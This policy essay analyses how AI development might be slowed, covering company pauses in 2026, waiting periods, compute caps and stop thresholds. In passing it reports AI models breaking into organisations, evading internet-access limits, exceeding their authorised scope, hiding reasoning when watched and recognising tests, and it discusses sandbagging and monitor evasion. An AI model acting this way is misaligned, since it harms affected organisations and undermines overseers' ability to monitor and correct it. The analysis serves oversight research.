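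The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends matching the response to how urgent the danger is and how bad it could become, with options to hand control back to people, reduce what a system can do, return to an earlier version or shut it down. Few governments could run such a scheme today. In the report's assessment of 24 countries, fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. In the others, an official with the power to declare an emergency might have no reliable way to learn that one had begun.

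## Slowing AI research without stopping it: the measures of 2026

Few governments were ready to act in 2026, so AI developers decided for themselves when to slow down. They tried several intermediate responses, which are measures that slow or restrict AI development without stopping it. Most followed an incident or a worrying test result, and each time the company chose what to stop and when to start again.

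### What the developers did

The table runs from the measures that interrupted the least research to the one that interrupted the most.

| Measure, 2026 | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra, September | Critical level in cybersecurity | Wide access to its full hacking abilities | Research, and a more limited public version | No end date |
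| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests | The public release planned for October | Work on later models | No new date |
| Anthropic halts external tests and pauses training environments, August | Its models had broken into real organisations during tests | External tests of hacking skills; the riskier practice tasks | Other training | Several weeks |
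| Anthropic delays pre-training, November | None, according to Amodei | The first stage of training its next model | Smaller experiments and safety work | At least six weeks |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | Its agents' attack on the company Hugging Face, and Astra's hacking skills | Training to prepare its latest models for release; its largest planned run | Other research | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August |
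| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models, September | A model got around limits on its internet access | Training, evaluation and use of tools | Safety and security work | No end date announced |

A company that restricts access to a model loses sales and part of its lead, but its researchers can keep working. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that this had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary on the company.

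Anthropic said in a post on 31 August that it had halted tests and paused training environments. On 28 September, Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that the release of GPT-6.1 Astra had been shelved.

OpenAI's August pause was broader because it affected training itself. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, calls it something AI companies "almost never do". She also reports that outside testers then told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that the company released it anyway. The pause gave OpenAI time to tighten its security, but the company did not have to satisfy the testers before going ahead.

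The September pause appears to be over. On 30 November OpenAI referred to it in the past tense, saying it had come "at a real competitive cost", but didn't say when it ended. By early December the blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*, was calling GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model. OpenAI could have done most of that model's training before the pause, but it probably wouldn't have released the model without evaluating it. In September the company had said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards. It set no public test for that confidence, so outsiders can't tell how it decided.

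### Six weeks without a large training run

Anthropic moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January. According to The Straits Times, Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if he was not satisfied with its security and safety work by January. The company used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to working on safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Anthropic also began training sensitive models on isolated computers, which makes the weights harder to steal.

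Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for some of the delay, but far from all of it. Lifland expects the delay to matter much less. In his group's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, an estimate he considers slightly too low. Both can be right because Amodei was describing the delay to one model, while Lifland was describing the effect on AI progress as a whole. If researchers spend those six weeks finding better training methods, they can use them all in January, so the next model starts late but from a better position.

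Outsiders also have few ways to check the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the run begin. Anthropic did mention a delay of "more than a month" in a stock-market filing on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The filing makes it likely that the delay was real, but it isn't evidence that the delay was long enough.

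### The waiting period

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei proposed five elements for a US law on the most advanced models: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a developer that finished a model significantly more capable than earlier ones would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially.

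Amodei wants a rule of this kind because self-improvement has no obvious starting point. He doesn't object to developers using AI to write code that filters data, as they have for years, but he does object to models building their successors without anyone intervening or understanding the process. A waiting period lets the routine uses continue with older models and delays the use of each new model in AI research.

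Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It applies after the company trains a model that advances the frontier, and work on alignment, security and safety is exempt.

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod. Reactor operators can push the rods partway into the core to lower the power without shutting the reactor down, and the waiting period likewise slows research without stopping it.

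### How a wait slows the improvement loop

During the wait, researchers use the best model that has already completed its own wait. How much they lose depends on how far that model lags behind the newest one.

In a simplified version of the loop, the speed of research is proportional to the ability of the best model that researchers may use. Suppose that ability would double every D days without a wait. With a wait of W days, researchers always work with a model that is W days older than the newest. If ability now doubles every T days, the older model has 2^(−W/T) times the ability of the newest one. Research runs at that fraction of its full speed, so

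T = D × 2^(W/T)

| Doubling time without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 240 days | 250 days | 279 days |
| 120 days | 129 days | 157 days |
| 30 days | 39 days | 60 days |

If ability would otherwise double every 240 days, a 60-day-old model is nearly as good as the newest, and the 60-day wait lengthens the doubling time by only 16%. If ability would otherwise double every 30 days, the same wait halves the speed of progress. The restriction therefore slows progress more as the AI research loop speeds up, and nobody has to measure the acceleration or declare a higher emergency level.

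This calculation attributes all progress to AI. People and additional compute also contribute, and a wait does not slow them, so the real effect would be smaller.

### How much time it would buy

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a more detailed model of how AI speeds up its own development, made by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Lifland, a member of the group, used its modelling to estimate the delay to two earlier milestones.

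| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a wait of 60 to 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The delay to superintelligence is longer than the wait because the wait applies again to each new model. Gould and Bostock explain that the delay isn't much longer because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

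They call the modelled delay "only" 126 days because Amodei argued in September that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gave "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a full year's delay would require a wait of about 174 days. The wait would probably have to be longer, because each day of waiting produces 2.6 days of delay under the 14-day rule but only 2.1 under the 60-day rule.

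Lifland's figures rest on generous assumptions. For the longer wait, he assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, but Anthropic's rule covers only models that advance the frontier. The company could also end the experiment at any time, and a competitor that didn't wait could reach the same milestones on its own schedule. The figures are medians from wide distributions. Both analyses rely on the AI Futures Project's work, so their agreement isn't an independent check.

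Lifland would prefer a period longer than 14 days, but he still welcomes the rule, partly because Anthropic will get practice at using it. Amodei argues in its defence that even a short delay stops a new model from starting work on the next generation immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen the delay.

The wait also gives evaluators time to examine a model before it helps to build its successor, a possible benefit that these forecasts don't measure. Without the wait, a model found on the tenth day to sabotage code could already have spent ten days tampering with the next model's training. Fourteen days may be enough to find such a fault, even if the wait delays superintelligence by little more than a month.

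Critics doubt that outsiders could enforce such rules. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work is exempt as safety research. The boundary is hard to draw, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it a better researcher. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that audits will have no force. He also writes that developers have not given embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

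### A version that auditors could check

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) addresses some of these problems. It suggests that developers send an auditor a hash of each checkpoint, a saved version of a model in training. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the exact weights, so the auditor can later confirm which version the company used without holding the model. For a set number of days after filing the hash, the company could use that version only for safety testing. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as how groups of agents behave together, take longer to find.

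The rule would apply to a family of models as soon as any version was substantially better than the last model to complete its wait, so a developer couldn't avoid it by improving in small steps. Suppose the last model to complete its wait scored 100 on some test, and a gain of 10 points counts as substantial. If its developer then trained versions that scored 104, 108 and 112, the third would bring the family under the rule because its score is compared with 100, not with the 108 of the version before it.

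There would be an exception for emergencies. If a model was already causing damage and the developer had just trained one that could counter it, the auditor could release that single version early for that purpose. A standards body or legislature would then confirm or withdraw the permission.

annawang decided against blocking the training of the next version during the wait. Developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and unused research advances would build up until training resumed. Anthropic's pre-training delay has the second of these drawbacks.

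The hash would show which version a company had registered and when. The auditor would also need records of what ran on the company's computers, to see what staff were doing with an unregistered copy.

### OpenAI's evolving limits

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal with a different emphasis. They want to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, even if developers align it perfectly, because they think people may be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding. The limit could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

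At each capability threshold in the same proposal, all companies would have to show safeguards that met the same standards, so that none would fall behind for being careful.

OpenAI suggests perplexity, together with other evaluations, as the most promising basis for these thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. If p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, then

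perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Suppose a model predicts a text one word at a time and gives the four correct words probabilities of 50%, 25%, 50% and 25%. Its perplexity is about 2.8, which means it was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and has published how its models' scores have changed over time.

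A shared number would make it easier to see when a model was approaching a threshold. But companies, which normally want the best possible score, would have a reason to prefer a worse one, because it would let them continue for longer without showing new safeguards. Everyone would also have to use the same unseen text and adjust for differences in how models divide words. Like the spread of influenza, perplexity is easier to measure than the danger it stands for, and it is a poor measure of abilities that a model gains after pre-training, such as using tools over many hours.

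The criterion for passing the first threshold would be monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing and why. OpenAI says its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Rodriguez gives the example of Astra, which wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. About half the time, it could also tell that it was being tested.

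The proposal doesn't specify a perplexity for any threshold, a required degree of monitorability or a limit relative to people. OpenAI accepts that interpreting the standards will take some judgement. Without these numbers, nobody can tell whether current models have already passed the first threshold.

### What governments could require

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) sets out four options for a US government that wanted to slow US AI companies. It suggests starting with the simplest and moving towards rules that would work better but take longer to prepare.

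- **A temporary pause on improving frontier models**, including models that companies use only internally. Companies could, for example, have to spend all their compute on running existing models for customers.
- **Minimum shares of compute** for customers and for safety research, perhaps 70% and 25%. That would leave 5% for everything else. Companies would publish nearly all the code and results of the safety research, so auditors wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety, and companies would gain less by disguising other work.
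- **A limit on the models that may do AI research**. Companies could use only models that had finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
- **A maximum level of risk**, judged by independent assessors, such as a 1% chance per month of a catastrophe that threatens humanity's survival.

The government would choose either the compute shares or the limit on models, not both. Lifland and colleagues regard the risk limit as ideal if officials could run it well, because a company could then choose the safest way to make progress. But the assessments would be subjective, which leaves room for incompetence or abuse. The example figure is also less cautious than it looks, because a 1% risk every month adds up to about 11% over a year.

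Unlike most graduated schemes, this sequence begins with the most drastic restriction, because that one is the easiest to enforce, and then replaces it with more precise ones. The order depends on how much preparation each measure needs, whereas nuclear emergency classes are ranked by danger.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) developed the compute option. Companies would disclose how they used their compute, an independent auditor would check the figures, and a cap would limit the share that went to improving capabilities. In one illustration, that share falls from 64% to 19%, while the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They don't expect a year to be enough, and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable.

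The cap depends on accurate records. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), on the proposal's website, describes a database in which a company would log each job's purpose, the model and data it used, and its hours of chip time. Dean and Larsen concede that basic record-keeping would not stand up to a company determined to cheat, but argue that further checks could limit the error to about 6%. A regulator could use the same records to verify a waiting period.

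A compute cap slows experiments as soon as it takes effect, while a waiting period changes nothing until the next model is ready. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, posted on the forum LessWrong, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as about equal to waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally use both, the cap for the immediate slowdown and the waiting period for the longer-term benefits. If one proved much easier to get into law, they would support that one.

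### Preparing without slowing anything yet

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, recommends steps that would make a later slowdown possible without starting one. Its recommendations build on a July 2026 open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Fist and Khan, who wrote about the letter for the institute, think that AI companies may be close to automating their research and that this could be dangerous. Because they are uncertain about both, they look for "low-regret" measures, which would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

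*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, IFP's list published on Noahpinion, starts by recommending that companies disclose how far they have automated their research, so that outside experts can follow the trend. IFP also wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance, and countries with national AI institutes to work together on the same tasks.

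These measures don't slow AI research, but they could speed up the response when someone decides to slow it. If officials needed six months after the trigger to train auditors and set up records, and a dangerous capability arrived after four, a compute cap would come two months too late. If they had prepared beforehand and needed only one month, the cap would be in place three months before the capability arrived. Lifland and colleagues think that the government could already order a pause with little preparation, but that preparing would make any slowdown more effective and less costly.

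### Comparing the measures

| Measure | When it takes effect | How to reverse it | Whether outsiders can check it | Expected slowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back a release | At once | Release the model | The release, but not internal use | Little or none |
| OpenAI's September pause | At once | Resume work | Only with access inside the company | No estimate |
| Anthropic's six-week pre-training delay | On the planned start date | Start the run | Hardly at all | 2 to 3 days |
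| 14-day wait at Anthropic | With the next frontier model | End the experiment | Only with access inside the company | 2 to 5 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait by law | With the next frontier model | Change the law | Yes, with hashes and compute records | 2 to 5 months |
| 15% cap on capabilities research | At once | Raise the cap | Yes, with audits | About a year |
| OpenAI's proposed thresholds | At each threshold | Show sufficient safeguards | Partly, through perplexity | No estimate |

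The estimates suggest that the measures companies adopted on their own slow progress by days or weeks, while those that would slow it by months need a law or an agreement between companies. All the estimates come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so the ranking of the measures is more reliable than the numbers. For instance, an error in how the model treats compute could make the cap look more effective than it is.

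Measures that are easy to reverse tend to be hard to verify. OpenAI could end its September pause with an internal message, which is convenient after a false alarm, but a competitor deciding whether to pause as well couldn't confirm that OpenAI's pause was still in force. A law is slower to change, which gives competitors more reason to rely on it.

What a slowdown achieves also depends on how foreign competitors respond. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. It predicts that limits on compute or on automated research would shrink the US lead but not eliminate it. Delaying releases doesn't slow the growth of capabilities, but it may be a reasonable way to protect the lead because it leaves Chinese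 companies with fewer new models to copy.

### Whether the measures formed a ladder

The table of what developers did looks like a graduated scheme only because it puts the measures in order afterwards. OpenAI escalated from August to September, but each pause was a reaction to what had just happened. The company had not said beforehand that it would halt training if a model evaded its internet restrictions, or what it would do if that happened again. Anthropic's November measures interrupted less research than OpenAI's pauses, although there had been no public finding that the danger had fallen.

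The restrictions on Astra are a partial exception, because OpenAI's framework had already tied the Critical level to stronger safeguards. But Rodriguez notes that since 2025 the same framework has allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Amodei has also made a promise that resembles a single stop threshold. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. He doesn't name a test result or event that would convince him of this, and thezvi sees no explanation of how he would find out. Without a trigger, employees and investors can't tell how close the company is to stopping.

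Improvising let OpenAI choose a pause that fitted the fault it had found, without waiting for anyone to agree that the fault met a definition. But nobody else could prepare. A regulator didn't know when to send inspectors, and other developers didn't know whether they should pause in a similar way after a similar incident of their own.

Anthropic has announced that in January 2027 it will either begin pre-training or extend the delay. The choice will depend on whether the company is satisfied with its progress on safety and security, and it alone decides what counts as satisfactory.

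## Should an AI pause come in steps?

Nuclear regulators, stock exchanges, volcano observatories and health officials settle in advance much of what AI companies were still improvising in 2026.

| Scheme | Signal | Levels | Attached actions | Who declares | Can levels be skipped? | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | Instrument readings and other conditions agreed in advance | Four classes, beside an automatic shutdown | Staffing and notification, then protection of the public | Emergency director on site; nobody for the shutdown | Yes | When the condition has gone, or with a recovery phase |
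| US stock market | Fall in the S&P 500 since the last close | Three | Two 15-minute halts, then closure for the day | Nobody | Mainly after 3:25 p.m. | After 15 minutes, or at the end of the day |
| Volcano alerts | Earthquakes, swelling and gas, judged together | Four to six | Closures and evacuation in Japan; none in the US or New Zealand | Usually scientists | Yes | When scientists lower the level |
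| WHO | Judgement of spread, severity and the need for coordination | Two since 2025 | Non-binding advice | Director-General | Yes | Advice lapses after three months; the emergency lasts until the Director-General ends it |
| OpenAI's capability levels | Tests of what a model can do | Two | Safeguards | OpenAI | Possible | No end date |
| AI companies' slowdowns in 2026 | Incidents, test results or general concern | None | Partial halts, delays, waiting periods | The company | No levels to skip | Usually when the company is satisfied |

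The reactor shutdown and the trading halt are automatic and rely on numbers that a machine can read. When people have to interpret several signs, the level they set usually brings only information or advice. Japan's volcano levels are an exception, because scientists interpret ambiguous signs and the level they set can mean that people should leave their homes.

Nuclear plants and AI companies both declare their own emergencies. But state officials review a nuclear plant's triggers every year, and the NRC checks afterwards whether staff declared an emergency on time. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), by contrast, the company itself defines the levels and judges the safeguards.

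Evaluators of AI systems have to weigh several ambiguous warning signs, as volcanologists do, but a company can switch off a training run, much as operators can shut down a reactor. Both graduated levels and a single stop are therefore possible for an AI pause.

### What steps would need

The argument for steps depends on four premises:

1. Some intermediate response reduces the danger and costs less than a halt.
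2. Early signals are informative about the danger.
3. Enough time passes between one level and the next for people to respond.
4. People will act on a low level.

If all four conditions hold, a graduated scheme protects people earlier and with less disruption than a single stop. If any one fails, the lower levels may do nothing or may delay the halt.

On current forecasts, intermediate responses would gain months only if they bound every company. When a measure slows progress also matters, because time is worth more later, when the risk is higher and better AI systems can help with safety research. Lifland and colleagues point out that limiting capabilities research to a fixed share of compute gains most of its time while AI capabilities are still fairly low. A limit on which models may do AI research has more of its effect later.

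IFP suggests that once automated research passes a threshold, companies should have incentives to shift staff and compute either to spreading existing AI more widely or to making further automation safer. This would probably cost a company less than a halt, because chips that serve customers still earn money.

### Whether early signals tell us enough

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the company's "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks in 2025, according to *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025). About a year and a half later, OpenAI designated its first Critical model in the same field. The two companies use different thresholds, but Google's alert was an early sign of rising risk.

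OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a more continuous signal, the logarithm of perplexity, where lower scores are better. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's own test data and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that models began to solve long-standing mathematics problems at about 0.76. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that the company expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. Outsiders could check that forecast if OpenAI kept publishing its scores. But the forecast extrapolates from a few points, and OpenAI published the link between scores and abilities only after the abilities had appeared.

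Models that recognise tests are a harder problem. GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test. Suppose a test catches 80% of the dangerous models that don't recognise it and none of those that do, because those hide what they can do. If half recognise it, the test catches 40% of dangerous models. Three such tests together would miss only 22% if models recognised each test independently. If each model recognises either all three or none, the tests would miss about 50%.

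A lower trigger on the same tests would not catch a model that hides its abilities, since the model would stay below both triggers. The lower levels therefore need different evidence, such as compute records, incidents or the pace of research. Developers might also train models to underperform. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks and having AI systems search the company's research for signs of such training.

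### How much time passes between levels

Suppose two levels use the same measure, and the second trigger is *k* times the first. If the measure doubles every D months, the time between the triggers is

D × log₂ *k*

For *k* = 4, the measure has to double twice between the levels. That takes eight months if it doubles every four months, and four weeks if it doubles every two weeks.

| Doubling time | Time between levels if *k* = 4 | *k* needed for 12 weeks between levels |
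|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 months | 1.6 |
| 1 month | 2 months | 6.8 |
| 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 64 |

METR's study of Anthropic's pace of progress took 11 weeks. If detecting that a trigger had been passed took as long, and officials needed one more week to decide, they would decide 12 weeks after the trigger. If the levels were eight months apart, officials would then have about 23 weeks to put a restriction into effect before the next trigger. If the levels were four weeks apart, they would decide eight weeks after the next trigger had passed. By then the measure would have doubled six times, to 64 times the first trigger and 16 times the second.

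Spacing the triggers further apart would restore the time to respond, but a trigger 64 times higher might already be past the point of danger. Faster evaluation is a better solution. If automated tests took three days and a decision took five, a four-week gap between triggers would leave 20 days to act.

The doubling time may also shrink. *AI breakout time*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the last fifth of the way to dangerous capabilities will take less time than the fifth before it, because each model speeds up work on its successor. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes three quarters as long as the last. A measure would then take seven months to reach 4 times its starting value, about four more to reach 16 times and about two more to reach 64 times. Intermediate levels are therefore most useful early on, because later ones may pass before anyone has finished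 responding to them.

### Whether anyone would act on a low level

Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro despite its early warning, though an early warning does not have to stop a release. Anthropic had delayed pre-training and, The Straits Times reports, recently paused the general release of new frontier models. But Tech Trenches notes that it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, during the pre-training delay.

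A company that holds back loses ground to its rivals. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The same article quotes Amodei calling Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company led by three months and lost six weeks each time it acted on a low emergency level, two false alarms would erase almost all of its lead.

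Companies are more likely to act on a low level if it also binds their competitors, or if the burden is small. Keeping records and rehearsing a shutdown are small burdens, but voluntarily delaying the next model usually is not. Of the four premises, this one is the least supported by what companies did in 2026.

### The case for one stop

A single threshold is easier to understand than several levels. Developers know what they may not do, and a government doesn't have to decide which level applies while the evidence is changing.

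A complete halt can also be easier to verify than a partial one. Any large training run would be a violation, whereas under a cap of 15% on capabilities research, inspectors would also have to work out what each job was for. But most proposals for a complete halt would let companies keep running existing models, so inspectors would still have to distinguish that use from training. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* sets out three possible standards for doing so quickly. Inspectors could account for more than 95% of all computation, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or recompute outputs so that almost no hidden data could pass through them. Its author would want at least one of these in place but knows of no demonstration that meets any of them.

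*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes making a slowdown verifiable by spacing out frontier releases by calendar time, since anyone can see a release date. Either side could also speed up again if the other broke the agreement. But outsiders can't tell from release dates what a company is using internally, and internal use drives the loop of AI improving AI.

More levels also give companies more to bargain over. Lifland and colleagues expect AI companies to press risk assessors to find their systems safe, and each boundary between levels would give companies another chance to do so. With a single threshold, companies would have only one number to dispute, though they would dispute it harder.

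A first level can also warn developers that a halt is close. A company that expected one might start its largest training run early, much as Chinese investors may have hurried to sell before the market closed in January 2016. A single stop can cause a rush too, but it gives developers no earlier official signal that a halt is near.

### Designs for a complete halt

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* bases its "pause button" on compute because tests for dangerous capabilities can miss dangers nobody has thought of. Regulators could build the threshold into the hardware, so that a large cluster of chips shuts down automatically when it exceeds the threshold. Experts would meet regularly to revise the threshold, and would lower it if a new model matched earlier ones with less compute.

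*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations (individual calculations). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

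The treaty thus has a middle level, but crossing into it could not serve as a warning. A cluster with the computing power of 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would pass the lower threshold in 100 seconds and the upper one in less than three hours. The spacing formula describes progress across many models and gives no protection when one decision can raise the measure a hundredfold within hours. Developers would therefore have to get approval before they start.

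Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research on better training methods. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today could be trained with 10²² after about four years, and the ban would no longer cover it.

Advocates of an early pause give several reasons not to wait. Nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous system. By the time one exists, chips will have spread to more places. A ban on training would also matter less, because governments would have to control the system's use as well, which requires more intrusive inspections. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) similarly treats limits on training, running models and post-training as separate capacities.

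A third proposal would enforce the halt by changing which chips are made. Factories would stop making chips that can train new models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. Nautilus interviewed two of the researchers behind this "hardwired pause", which could last about ten years. In an article carried by Mint, three of the researchers say it is feasible because the supply chain has few suppliers. One Dutch company makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on one German company for mirrors. The researchers acknowledge that governments would need a thorough count of existing chips, and that the companies with approved models could become monopolists.

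Such a pause would be hard to evade or reverse, but slow to begin. Governments would have to inspect existing chips until enough new ones were available, so the plan couldn't serve as an emergency stop for a danger weeks away. An automatic limit in the hardware could take effect in time if it were already installed.

Häggström compares slowing down to driving more gently towards a canyon in fog, and he calculates how much time 14-day waits would gain. He assumes that Anthropic would no longer be able to stop its AI after six more generations of Claude models. If progress stopped completely during each wait, the waits would delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He concludes that Anthropic should stop regardless of what its competitors do. His calculation shows that a 14-day wait isn't enough, but it isn't an argument against longer waits or a compute cap.

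Lifland proposes pausing immediately and taking gradual steps afterward. The pause is partly meant to show China that the United States is serious. If talks then failed, American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

### Why a single stop might go unused

A stop threshold low enough to be safe will halt a lot of harmless work. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models already in wide use, took about four and five times as much compute as the 10²⁴ limit allows. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows where the danger begins, and a limit set too high could be catastrophic. They accept that the agreement would mean forgoing useful AI and giving up the US lead. People who think the danger is remote will see most of these losses as the result of a false alarm.

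In January 2020, WHO's emergency committee hesitated over an all-or-nothing choice. A government whose only response to AI risk was to halt an industry would have a much stronger reason to hesitate. An automatic trigger removes that hesitation when the threshold is reached, but politicians still have to vote for the trigger beforehand, and Scher and colleagues say that the political will does not yet exist.

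Their own answer, which they describe as one possible path and not a recommendation, is to build up to the halt in six stages. The United States and China would first make a joint declaration and share information, then warn each other before major training runs. Next they would negotiate and test verification, and then impose the ban. In the last two stages, they would solve the problems of superintelligence and then build it safely. The stages advance with political agreement rather than rising danger, so a sudden threat could arrive while the countries were still at the second stage.

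A halt also needs a plan for ending it. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes "red-lighting", which stops progress, from "green-lighting", which approves further steps once they are safe enough. A halt can start with red-lighting alone, but if it can't hold for long, questions about what to approve quickly become urgent. Green-lighting is also harder to arrange internationally, because assessors might need to see each country's algorithms. Pachocki's plan tries to set the exit conditions in advance. According to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, he wants an initial industry-wide limit and milestones that developers must reach before exceeding it.

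### An illustrative hybrid

A government could combine preparatory levels with an automatic stop. The scheme below illustrates how, using placeholder numbers. It assumes that the government has authority over every large data centre in the country, that developers register a limit for each large training run before it starts, and that everyone measures log-perplexity on the same secret text.

| | Prepare | Restrict | Stop |
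|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI progress reaches 1.5 times its pace before automation, or a model shows an early-warning capability | Progress reaches twice that pace, or evaluators can't establish what a model can do | Two of three monitors show that a run has passed its registered limit, or that its records have stopped arriving |
| Action | Auditors receive compute records daily; staff rehearse a halt; research continues | New models wait 60 days before doing AI research; no run may exceed the largest so far | Data centres halt the run and bar AI systems from AI research; customers keep existing models |
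| Who declares | The developer or an outside auditor, whichever acts first | The regulator, within five days; without a decision, the level takes effect | Nobody; the regulator or developer may also order it by hand |
| Skip rule | No earlier level | Prepare need not come first | Neither level need come first |
| Expiry | Six months unless renewed | Three months unless renewed; sooner if the pace falls below 1.5 | None; ends when outside assessors confirm that the cause has gone, with a public review every 30 days |

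The Prepare level disrupts little, so people can declare it on weak evidence. It is close to what Carlsmith calls "building the brakes", or making restraint possible in case it proves necessary. The Restrict level slows research and gives evaluators time. Neither level has to be declared before a stop, just as a nuclear reactor can scram, or shut down rapidly, before anyone declares an Alert.

A machine can record every trigger for the stop. A run's registered limit might be a log-perplexity of 0.72, which would leave a small margin before the range where OpenAI expects new abilities. Suppose the monitors fail independently, and each wrongly reports a breach in 1% of runs and misses 5% of real breaches. If two of three monitors have to agree, false stops fall to about 0.03% and missed breaches to about 0.7%. Requiring both of two monitors to agree would cut false stops further but raise missed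 breaches to nearly 10%.

No instrument measures whether a model is dangerous, so the machines enforcing the stop can only apply limits that people chose earlier. Those people also hold a great deal of power. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objected that the regulator would be the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. Fixed triggers and public reviews would reduce that risk, but the regulator could still abuse its power to order a stop by hand.

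### Trying to break the hybrid

A sudden jump in capability could carry a developer past both preparatory levels before its pace was next estimated. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold, which Scher and colleagues equate to two years of ordinary progress. Allowing levels to be skipped would deal with a similar advance, and the log-perplexity limit would still halt the training run if the advance improved prediction. A compute limit alone would fail, because the run could stay within it and reach results that previously took seven times as much compute.

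Improvements after pre-training are more dangerous, because they may not lower perplexity. A jump of that kind would trigger nothing until somebody tested the model, and by then developers might already be using it to help build the next one. The hybrid fails here unless the 60-day wait applies to every frontier model at all times. Permanent limits on visitor numbers make sense for the same reason at volcanoes that erupt without warning. The wait would slow research even when nothing was wrong, but that seems reasonable given how poor the warnings are.

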